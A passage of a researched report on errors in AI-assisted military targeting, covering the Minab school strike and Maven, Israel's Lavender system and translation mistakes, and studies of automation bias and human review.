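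The delay may have had practical consequences, because commanders did not have details they could have used to check other records for the same fault. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers could see what the inquiry had learned from its interviews while US forces were still striking Iran. The inquiry's findings reached Centcom in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted the report withheld until at least after the November 3 elections, and it had not been released by early December.

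### The dispute over AI's part

The New York Times reported on March 11 that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the error. Officials thought this unlikely and considered the mistake a common kind of human error in wartime. Many people had blamed AI in the first days after the strike because the US military was known to be using Anthropic's Claude and the Maven Smart System in the war.

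A week later, Albergotti (2026) argued for that view in Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign told him that the compound had probably come from a target list that people had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed the changes in the satellite pictures, and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more material than human analysts. He wrote that a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters had found it even in Iranian business listings.

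In September, officials who had worked directly on the inquiry gave Bloomberg a different account. They said some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It was unclear why they expected this. Palantir responded that its software was not responsible for finding faults in the data. The officials also listed the rushed schedule, the gaps in the data and the staff cuts as causes.

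These accounts agree that the error began with people, who classified the building and failed to correct the entry. Nobody has reported that a language model wrote the entry or invented a military use for the school, so Minab was not a case of hallucination. Analysts can build a faulty list and other staff can still trust the software that processes it.

The accounts conflict over how the site became a target for the first day. Albergotti wrote that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites it has already identified. If so, AI would have had almost no part in the choice of Minab. The officials on the inquiry said that staff entered the site into Maven with the wrong classification and that it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Both claims could be true if Maven's AI only sorted the list and a simpler function made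 the recommendation, but no one has publicly said which function did what.

The inquiry officials are the better witnesses on this point because they had studied the strike itself and spoke six months later. Much of what Albergotti's sources said was about the usual procedure, and he reported it with words such as "likely" and "would have". Still, neither group was neutral. Officers who had approved a bad record had a reason to blame the software, and anyone invested in Maven's success had a reason to blame the record. Readers can't tell how much these interests affected either account.

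Albergotti's claim that AI could have caught the error is plausible, but nobody is known to have run the check he describes. Software that compares new satellite pictures with old ones would probably have detected a new wall and a painted sports field. According to the experts he interviewed, human reviewers would normally look over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send a site to such software if they saw something odd. Bloomberg reported that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag anything odd for them. If both accounts apply to Minab, reviewers were waiting for an alert from Maven, while the comparison software would run only after a reviewer became suspicious.

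CNN's report that the databases already marked old records raises the question of why staff would have needed Maven to do it. The marks may not have carried over when Maven imported the records, so that a targeteer working in Maven saw an entry with no warning. Senior commanders may have seen the warnings while the staff below them did not. Or the staff may have known about the warnings and assumed that Maven was checking for something more, such as a conflict between an entry and recent imagery. If the marks were lost in the import, the connection between the systems was itself a cause of the strike. A copy of what Maven displayed for Minab in late February would show whether this happened.

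Such a copy may not exist, or may not settle the question. In a separate case, a US airstrike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If the same is true of Minab, investigators would have to reconstruct AI's role by interviewing people about what they believed the software was doing.

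### Which links depended on AI

The United States had made a very similar error without AI 27 years before Minab. In both cases, people trusted an outdated record they were given. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

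Most of the reported links in the Minab chain could have occurred in 1999. A few could not.

| Link in the chain | Would it have happened without AI? | Account |
|---|---|---|
| The school building kept its military label | Yes | The New York Times |
| The 2019 note stayed in an unconnected tool | Yes | Los Angeles Times |
| Analysts updated fixed sites last | Probably, though a shorter target list would have left them more time | Harici |
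| Commanders approved records despite warnings | Possibly, since the pressure came from the war plan | Straight Arrow News |
| No civilian-harm staff reviewed the site | Yes | Los Angeles Times |
| Staff prepared target lists in minutes | No | Los Angeles Times |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag old data | No | Los Angeles Times |

The uncertain rows depend on how AI's speed affected the war plan. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalize targets. Maven may have made that demand look achievable. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven replaced "eight or nine systems" and let commanders go from identifying a target to attacking it in one program, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Staff who had to move each target by hand between eight systems might have told their commanders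 that 1,000 strikes in a day were impossible. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly.

A slower process would not necessarily have spared the school. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list, so the Minab base could easily have been among the first 200 targets as well as the first 1,000. If the faulty entry had gone uncorrected, the missiles would have hit the same building. A shorter list would have helped only if analysts had used the extra time to check each site.

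A rough calculation, with an assumed time per target, suggests that they could have checked a long list too. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a target's entry with a recent satellite picture and to search for the surrounding buildings on a public map. For 1,000 targets the work comes to

1,000 × 0.5 hours = 500 hours

or ten hours for each of 50 analysts. If a proper check took three hours, the same 50 people would need six such days. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. Many of them were busy with moving targets, and satellite pictures of some sites would have been hard to interpret. Even so, a basic check of the fixed targets seems to have been possible within the weeks of preparation, and the hours that Maven saved on preparing lists could have gone toward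 it.

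## Misread words, names and objects in AI-assisted targeting

At Minab, people had mislabeled a building. Software can make the same kind of mistake with a word in a phone call, a name on a list or a vehicle in a photograph. Some of the best-described examples come from Israel's wars in Gaza and Lebanon, where an intelligence officer said he caught two such errors before anyone acted on them.

### Two errors that an Israeli officer caught

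In *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) of the Associated Press (AP) investigated how the Israeli military used commercial AI after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. AP reporters interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers. The military intercepts phone calls, texts and audio messages on a large scale and uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to compile, transcribe and translate them. Staff can then compare the results with the military's own targeting systems.

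An intelligence officer told the AP that translation software once confused two meanings of an Arabic word, which can refer to a payment or to the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person verifying the translation did not notice at first, and people who had been talking about money could have ended up on target lists. The AP did not print the word, but it may come from the Arabic root q-b-d, which covers both gripping something and collecting money.

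Translation software picks the meaning that best fits the surrounding words. A full sentence about wages makes the choice easy, but people on the phone often leave out what the other person already knows. "Has it arrived yet?" could refer to a salary or a weapon. The officer who caught the error presumably knew the word's everyday meaning and saw that it suited the conversation better. The Israeli military says an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated call used to identify a target. Someone had already reviewed this call and missed the error, and the second officer, who caught it, said he was there by chance.

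The second error involved an Excel spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 high school students from one area of Gaza, and the system misidentified them as potential militants. Several people's profiles contained the file, and the officer said it was the only incriminating evidence in them.

The AP did not explain how an exam list came to look incriminating. The software may have treated having the same document as a sign of association. If a known Hamas member had the file on his phone, perhaps because his son was taking the exam, the software could have linked him to every name on it. Or it may have misclassified the columns of names as a membership roll. The officer could recognize the file as a school exam list from its title and contents. The account does not make clear whether he protected only the few people whose profiles contained the file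 or all 1,000 students.

Both errors were further from an attack than the Chinese ship error. The AP reported no planned strike on the students or on the people who had discussed payments, and other staff might have caught the mistakes later. Both accounts seem to come from the same unnamed officer, who said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations. The AP did not report whether anyone died as a result.

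The OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, soon misreported the story. It lists the students as victims of wrongful targeting that caused civilian casualties, although the AP had written only that they could have been wrongly flagged. Anyone who uses the database to count incidents would therefore record an error that was caught as a killing.

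The AP also investigated a strike in which nobody caught the error. In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike hit a car in southern Lebanon and killed three girls, aged 10 to 14, and their grandmother as they fled the fighting. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had probably pinpointed a house and that other intelligence could have placed a person there before a car left it. He thought earlier information might have led to the wrong house, or the military might have hit the wrong vehicle. The military denied using AI during the airstrike and refused to say whether AI had helped select the target. The public account therefore does not establish whether software or a person made the wrong identification.

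### How Lavender marked people

Lavender is an Israeli system that helps analysts find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham (2024) revealed it that April in *‘Lavender’*, an article in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the Gaza war. An officer who used the system told the Associated Press that it ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The evidence includes intercepted calls and family ties, such as having a father who is a known militant and has been in prison.

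Systems like this usually start with people whose status the analysts already know. The software finds features that known militants share, then scores other people by how closely they match. Someone has to choose the score above which a person counts as a suspect. A lower cutoff finds more militants but also flags more people who only resemble them.

According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the system's false matches included people who shared a militant's name and people who had inherited a militant's phone number. In the second case, the number had belonged to a militant and the old calls were real, so the software was wrong only about who had the phone now.

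The definition of a target also mattered. A source quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the military used a broader definition, the system began to mark police officers and civil defense workers. The source said these people helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger Israeli soldiers. The system was finding the kind of person its users had asked for, so a better algorithm would not have fixed this.

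Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10%, which would mean some 3,700 of the 37,000. One of them said the military knew in advance that a tenth of the people marked for assassination did not belong to Hamas's military wing at all, according to ScheerPost's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official Targeted* (2024). Abraham reported that the figure came from a manual check of a random sample of several hundred people. If staff checked 300 and found 30 errors, the usual 95% margin would be

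1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) ≈ 0.034

so the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. The definition of an error is a bigger source of doubt. Under a broad definition of an operative, a marked police officer counts as a success, and the error rate falls although the same people are on the list. The staff also had to judge each case from intelligence files, which may have contained some of the same misleading phone records.

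One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, just long enough to make sure the person was male. In the early weeks of the war, officers did not have to study the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the AP that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike.

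The Israeli military says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one, according to Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos*. It acknowledges that Lavender exists but calls it a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, and says a person's being listed in it is not enough to justify an attack.

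Part of this dispute is about words, since software that connects records about suspected militants can also score each suspect. The more important disagreement is over how much other evidence officers looked for before a strike. The two accounts could both be accurate, because the military describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did under pressure in the first weeks of the war.

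### What has emerged since 2024

The military's position looks somewhat different now. In September 2026, Ben Kimon reported in *The technology at the center of the NAZA storm*, a Hebrew article for the news site Ynet, that security officials acknowledged using various algorithms to incriminate targets. The officials said at least two people are involved even with the most advanced products. An intelligence officer has to approve the target, they said, and then a commander in the operations branch has to approve the strike. The officials were unnamed, so their statement is weaker than an official admission, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Lavender only organizes records. The AP's account of a score from 0 to 100 also supports Abraham on this point.

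Lavender's error rate is still in doubt. The documentary *NAZA* (the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage), by Abraham and Rachel Szor, draws on testimony from intelligence officers and soldiers, Balmer (2026) reported for Reuters in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*. One person in the film says Lavender had a 15% margin of error and attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. Screen Daily reports that, according to the film, the military considered a 15% error rate acceptable.

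These numbers don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. A person can have several phones, so 37,000 people could account for 60,000 numbers. The reported error rate could be 15% rather than 10% because the military lowered the cutoff or because the two sources counted different things. But Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not independent confirmation. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticized it for giving too little information about its witnesses. For example, one interviewee says a strike based on Lavender's analysis killed an elderly woman and her family, but the film gives no date, place or second source.

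Another criticism concerns the 20-second reviews. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that the film treats early intelligence assessments as final decisions to strike. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its witnesses included people involved in final authorization. If the critics are right, the review that Abraham's source described may have been only one of several. The later reviews would matter most if they checked again whether the person was a militant. Reviewers who only estimated civilian deaths and chose a weapon could have done both well and still approved a strike on the wrong man.

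Some of the military's harshest critics don't regard the error rate as the main problem. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI allowed the military to attack far more targets, and that greater precision became a reason to use more force. His argument is about the policy of bombing homes, which would remain even if Lavender never confused two people. Under that policy, a correct match can also lead to the deaths of a militant's whole family. Still, more strikes can mean more mistakes even when the error rate is lower. A system that is wrong 5% of the time causes 250 wrongful attacks across 5,000 targets, compared with 100 for a system that is wrong 10% of the time across 1,000.

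### Faces and confidence scores

Israeli intelligence has also used face recognition. The software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for known people and reports a match when two are similar enough. A scarf, a wound or a bad camera angle leaves less information to compare, and the more wanted people there are in the database, the more likely it is that one of them resembles a passerby.

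The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli soldiers had detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint in Gaza after face recognition cameras picked him out. They released him after two days. The newspaper later reported that new AI tools, which the intelligence unit 8200 built with reservists from companies such as Google and Meta, sometimes led to wrong identifications and civilian deaths, according to Ben Kimon. A wrongly detained man can answer questions about who he is, but if the same match leads to an airstrike, the error may never be discovered.

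According to The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), Israeli systems have routinely operated with confidence as low as 80% that a target is legitimate. If 80% was the minimum, most targets may have scored higher, so the figure doesn't show that one target in five was wrong. The score is also the software's own estimate, and someone has to test it against known cases. About 80% of the matches that score 80% should be correct. If only half are, the software's scores are too high and its users need a higher cutoff.

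Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force program for recognizing missiles was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its own scores indicated 90%. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. A targeteer could not have told from the scores that the program was working outside the conditions it was trained on.

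### How accurately Maven recognizes objects

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time and attributed the figure to the Defense Department. The figure probably comes from work with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Bloomberg described in February 2024. In that work, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy could fall below 30% in snow.

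So the figure was at least two years old when Livingstone used it during the Iran war. Image recognition has improved since then, so 60% is probably too low for the current version on a clear day. But there is no good way to guess by how much, because the result depends heavily on the pictures used in the test.

It is also unclear what "correctly" means here. Testers normally measure two things:

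precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects present

Suppose a picture shows 100 tanks, and the software marks 75 objects as tanks, of which 60 really are tanks. Its precision is 60/75, or 80%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Precision matters most to a commander worried about hitting a school bus, and recall matters most when the worry is an ambush. Maven's 60% could mean that it missed four tanks in ten (if the figure is recall) or that four in ten of the objects it marked as tanks were something else (if it is precision). The second is far more dangerous for anyone nearby.

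Weather and terrain affect a classifier's results because it learns from patterns of light and shape. Snow hides the edges of a vehicle and the tracks behind it. In a desert, a dusty truck may be almost the same color as the ground, and a long shadow can change its apparent outline. Camouflage, which a Ukrainian drone developer discussed with Livingstone, is intended to make vehicles hard to recognize. More training pictures from snowy or sandy places would help, but a military may have few pictures of a new enemy's vehicles where it is about to fight.

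A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use to someone checking a target. A more useful test result would describe the specific task, such as finding a particular type of missile launcher in winter from a particular drone. It would also report how many launchers the software missed and how many other vehicles it marked by mistake.

### Why a false match is harder to notice than a blank

If software gives no answer, the analyst knows that the question is still open. If the translation program had left the Arabic word for "payment" untranslated, the person checking it would have had to ask what it meant. Instead, the program produced a sentence about a weapon. Transcription software can even fill gaps with invented speech. OpenAI has acknowledged that its Whisper model, which handles Arabic, can produce text that nobody said, including violent language.

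The file on a wrongly matched person also contains true information. If a man has inherited a militant's phone number, an analyst who checks whether he lives at the address in the file will find that he does, even though he is the wrong man. Abraham described a second system, "Where's Daddy?", that tracked marked people and was used to time attacks for when they entered their families' homes. It could have accurately tracked a man who had been marked by mistake.

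A check is useful only if a wrong match is likely to fail it. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 80 of the 100 are men. Confirming that each person is male removes the 20 women and leaves 80 errors among 980 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to only about 8%. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each person instead of 20 seconds would do little better if the extra time went into confirming addresses.

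| Wrong label | True details that came with it | A check of the label itself |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of a payment taken for talk of a weapon | The callers' names and numbers, and the time of the call | An Arabic speaker listens to the recording |
| Students taken for militants | Real names in a real file | Someone opens the file and reads it |
| A phone's new owner taken for the old one | A working number and a home address | Someone finds out who uses the phone now |
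| A truck taken for a missile launcher | Exact coordinates and a recent picture | Someone looks at an image from another sensor or angle |

These checks take longer because the analyst has to go back from the summary to the original material. The AP reported that a person's profile includes the names, numbers and times attached to intercepted calls, but that listening to the audio or seeing a translated transcript takes an extra step. The details that make a match look solid are therefore easier to reach than the content of the calls.

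True details can make a false label more convincing. In 2017, a Palestinian man posted a photograph of himself in front of a bulldozer at the West Bank settlement where he worked, with the Arabic caption "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" and "hurt them", and Israeli police arrested him, Euronews (2017) reported. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photograph seemed to support the translation. Any Arabic speaker who read the caption could have spotted the mistake. The police released him after a few hours of questioning.

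## Why human reviewers accept wrong AI output

An Israeli officer who was there to catch translation errors missed one when software mistranslated talk of a payment as talk of a weapon. Automation bias is researchers' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong output, as the analyst did when passing on a chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software raised no alert, as some Centcom staff reportedly did when they expected Maven to flag old data.

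The commanders who prepared the boarding don't fit either description. As far as anyone has reported, they did not know AI was involved, so they trusted a colleague's document rather than a machine. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. A reviewer with no time and no access to the sources will pass many errors even with a balanced view of AI.

### Little time

AI has sped up the production of claims much more than the checking of them. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes analysts who get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days while others validate the sources and approve the product. Anyone under pressure to publish will be tempted to shorten that wait, even though people find mistakes during it.

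Some longer-serving intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, told CNN that the technology had pushed analysts to produce and distribute intelligence faster, which could lead to mistakes, according to Știrile ProTV. Another source said AI lets people "get to a bad idea faster", as quoted by Hindustan Times. These are impressions, and nobody has published figures on how many more reports analysts now write. But more reports would leave a supervisor less time to check each one. If four analysts write four reports each per day and their supervisor has two hours for review, each report gets seven and a half minutes. If the analysts triple their output, each report gets two and a half.

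One of Abraham's sources described reviews of 20 seconds per person in Gaza, the best-known example of a short review. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, giving reviewers more time would have changed little, because commanders had already decided how much doubt to accept.

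Experiments have not isolated the effect of decision time very well. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch answers. Participants switched to the AI's answer only about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, which allowed less time or hid more of the aircraft. Comparing seven seconds with ten provides little evidence about the difference between two minutes and a day.

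### No view of the underlying evidence

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave participants unlimited time to decide but no chance to recheck the evidence. Participants saw eight gray images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

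The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong. Participants did not learn during the task whether an answer was correct. The researchers ran the experiment once in a laboratory and once online.

| Result | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
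| Kept it after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed the decision about firing after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have done better by ignoring the robot. When it agreed with them and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement was random.

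Deferring to the robot was reasonable, however. The people who changed their answers had started out only about 50% confident, compared with about 66% for those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who half remembers an image has good reason to listen to a more capable partner. The participants' mistake was believing that the robot was capable, which they had no way to test.

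In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiment, by contrast, participants could see the features that settled the answer, and young civilians followed wrong AI advice only about 18% of the time. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if people resist bad advice better when they can check it themselves.

A commander reading an intelligence report is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article by intelligence practitioners, points out that the finished product usually omits the other explanations an analyst considered and the analyst's doubts about the sources. A commander with ten extra minutes but no access to the intercepts can only reread the same summary.

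### Fluent and confident text

Holbrook and colleagues found that people changed their identifications almost entirely because a machine disagreed with them. The machine's manner had only a small effect, although critics often blame smooth prose for people's trust in chatbots. People changed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid robot that reacted to their choices disagreed, compared with 65.1% when the disagreement came from a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

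What people are told about the adviser's testing may matter more. In a later run of the aircraft task, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the label is accurate. A standard intelligence report carries a similar assurance, which was false in the ship episode.

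None of these experiments used a language model, which can give a page of reasons along with its verdict. Those reasons may persuade a hurried reader who would have questioned a label alone. They can also expose an error, because a reader can look up a cited document and find that it concerns another ship. Horowitz and Kahn mention models that cite nonexistent articles under the names of real authors. Such a citation may reassure a reader who doesn't try to open it, so the effect of fluent text probably depends on whether the reader has the time and access to check the sources.

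### The belief that someone else, or the system, has checked

*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants looked at scanning results for several people and had to pick out the terrorist. Half worked without help, and practically none of them chose person C. The other half were told that an AI had identified C, and 35% of them chose C. Asked why, they wrote that AI does not make mistakes, or that it has access to virtually everything on the internet, which meant they were treating its answer as the result of a search they had not seen.

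People in an organization can also assume that their colleagues have checked the output. An analyst may assume that a chatbot has compared its sources, a supervisor that the analyst has read them, and a planner that the supervisor has asked the analyst about them. Each assumption is reasonable, since nobody can repeat everyone else's work. But according to TechRadar, officials told CNN that practices for checking AI output vary across the military. Someone who receives a document from another command therefore can't tell what was checked.

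Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people accept wrong output more often from a consistently accurate tool than from one whose accuracy varies. In an invented example, a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and wary reviewers catch 60, leaving 40. A better tool makes only 50 errors, but its reviewers have mostly stopped checking and catch five, leaving 45. In practice, a large enough gain in accuracy would outweigh the loss of attention. But because better accuracy can hide that loss, a commander who hears that a tool has improved should also ask whether people are still checking its output.

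Taking an AI tool away does not immediately restore independent judgment. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had classified images with a biased AI's help kept making its errors when they worked alone. In the third experiment, the number of errors did not fall over the unaided trials. If analysts pick up a tool's errors in this way, a second analyst who has used the same chatbot for months may be a poor check on the first, even when working without it.

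### The cost of raising a doubt late

An operation under way continues unless someone decides to stop it. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. An officer who halts a boarding over a suspicion that proves groundless has made a visible mistake alone, but if the officer says nothing and the intelligence is wrong, dozens of people share the blame.

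A simple calculation shows how this can silence a justified doubt. Let p be the probability that the report is false, W the cost to the officer if a false report leads to an operation, and D the cost to the officer of stopping a sound one. Speaking up is worthwhile when

p > D / (D + W)

Early on, an objection only delays some paperwork. If the officer puts the harm of a needless objection (D) at 1 and the harm of accepting a false report (W) at 100, a 1% chance of error is enough to object. With aircraft in the air and a general waiting, D might be 25, which raises the threshold to 25/125, or 20%. An officer who sees a 10% chance of error would therefore object early on but not at this stage. If shared blame lowers W to 20 while D stays at 25, the officer would need to be more than 55% sure that the report is false.

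Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship when planes were already in the air, so a doubt raised late can still stop an operation. But that case became public because someone acted on the doubt. When an officer keeps a doubt private and the intelligence happens to be right, there is no incident to report.

### Civilians, cadets and distrust of AI

The West Point study, which Horowitz and Kahn co-wrote, gives a reason to doubt their 2023 argument that ordinary adults could stand in for military staff in the aircraft task. They had argued that fairly junior personnel do such work and that there was no reason to expect those personnel to judge differently. The study compared 236 cadets, tested in May 2025, with 702 university-educated participants aged 25 or younger from the nine-country survey.

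In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, a total that includes trials in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. Another possibility is that some civilians were clicking through the survey without much effort. They got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce, although those rounds had clear pictures and no time limit. The cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with their first answer. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. The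 civilians also took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is probably too high. The researchers say they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of them when the advice is random. But each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives

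236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The cadet analysis has 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, including many where the cadet already agreed with a correct AI and had no reason to change their answer.

Rejecting correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Training reviewers only to be suspicious would produce more such errors. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026) defines the aim as reliance that changes with the quality of the advice.

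Some people are better than others at judging when to accept an AI's answer. Horowitz and Kahn examined how often participants with little confidence in their own ability corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, when they switched to the AI's answer. About 50% of switches were corrections among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most.

None of these participants worked as an intelligence analyst. Cadets have some military training but have not spent years reading intercepts, and Holbrook's samples included no relevant experts. Their task was also deliberately unlike real targeting, so the percentages should not be applied to an operations center. It is safer to assume that trained staff are open to the same influences, but measuring how much would require testing them with the tools they actually use.

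### Are younger analysts more trusting?

Știrile ProTV reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts are used to AI tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. The nine-country experiment suggests that familiarity matters more than age. The estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer was 19% for people least familiar with AI, rose to 29% as familiarity grew, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Age made almost no difference once Horowitz and Kahn accounted for other factors. Switching is not always a mistake, but the pattern fits their theory that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

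The cadets were about 23 years old on average, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans. Among civilians of the same age, clearly more agreed. Being young therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people trust AI blindly. An analyst who uses a chatbot every day for emails and summaries may be in the riskiest position, because they have practiced a lot on tasks where errors are rare or harmless but have little experience of how the tool fails on a cargo manifest.

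Rank may also explain what the sources noticed. Junior analysts are less able to refuse a deadline, and they write the first drafts, so their errors are the ones senior colleagues see. If rank is the explanation, a 50-year-old in the same job would make many of the same mistakes.

### What "human in the loop" requires

Officials usually answer worries about AI errors by pointing to the human in the loop, who must approve a machine's output before it leads to action. "We follow the law and humans make decisions", Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Lyngaas wrote that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain the military may use AI. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over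 the use of force", but it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not chatbots that help write intelligence reports.

Hegseth's statement may well be accurate, but having a human in the loop does not guarantee that errors are caught. In the ship episode, humans were involved throughout. An analyst distributed the report and commanders ordered the preparations before officials found the error. One of CNN's sources, quoted by Hindustan Times, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

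The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House group, held a hearing on AI targeting two days before CNN published its story. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). One witness, Mysyshyn, spoke of an "approval button", a phrase that fits the situation of a reviewer who can approve an output but has no means of judging it. Hehir (2026) had warned in April, in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, that someone could approve a partly hallucinated assessment in seconds.

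The argument for deciding quickly is that an enemy may decide faster. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders will have to decide in battle. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, compared the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors, but acknowledged that a military sometimes has to move quickly.

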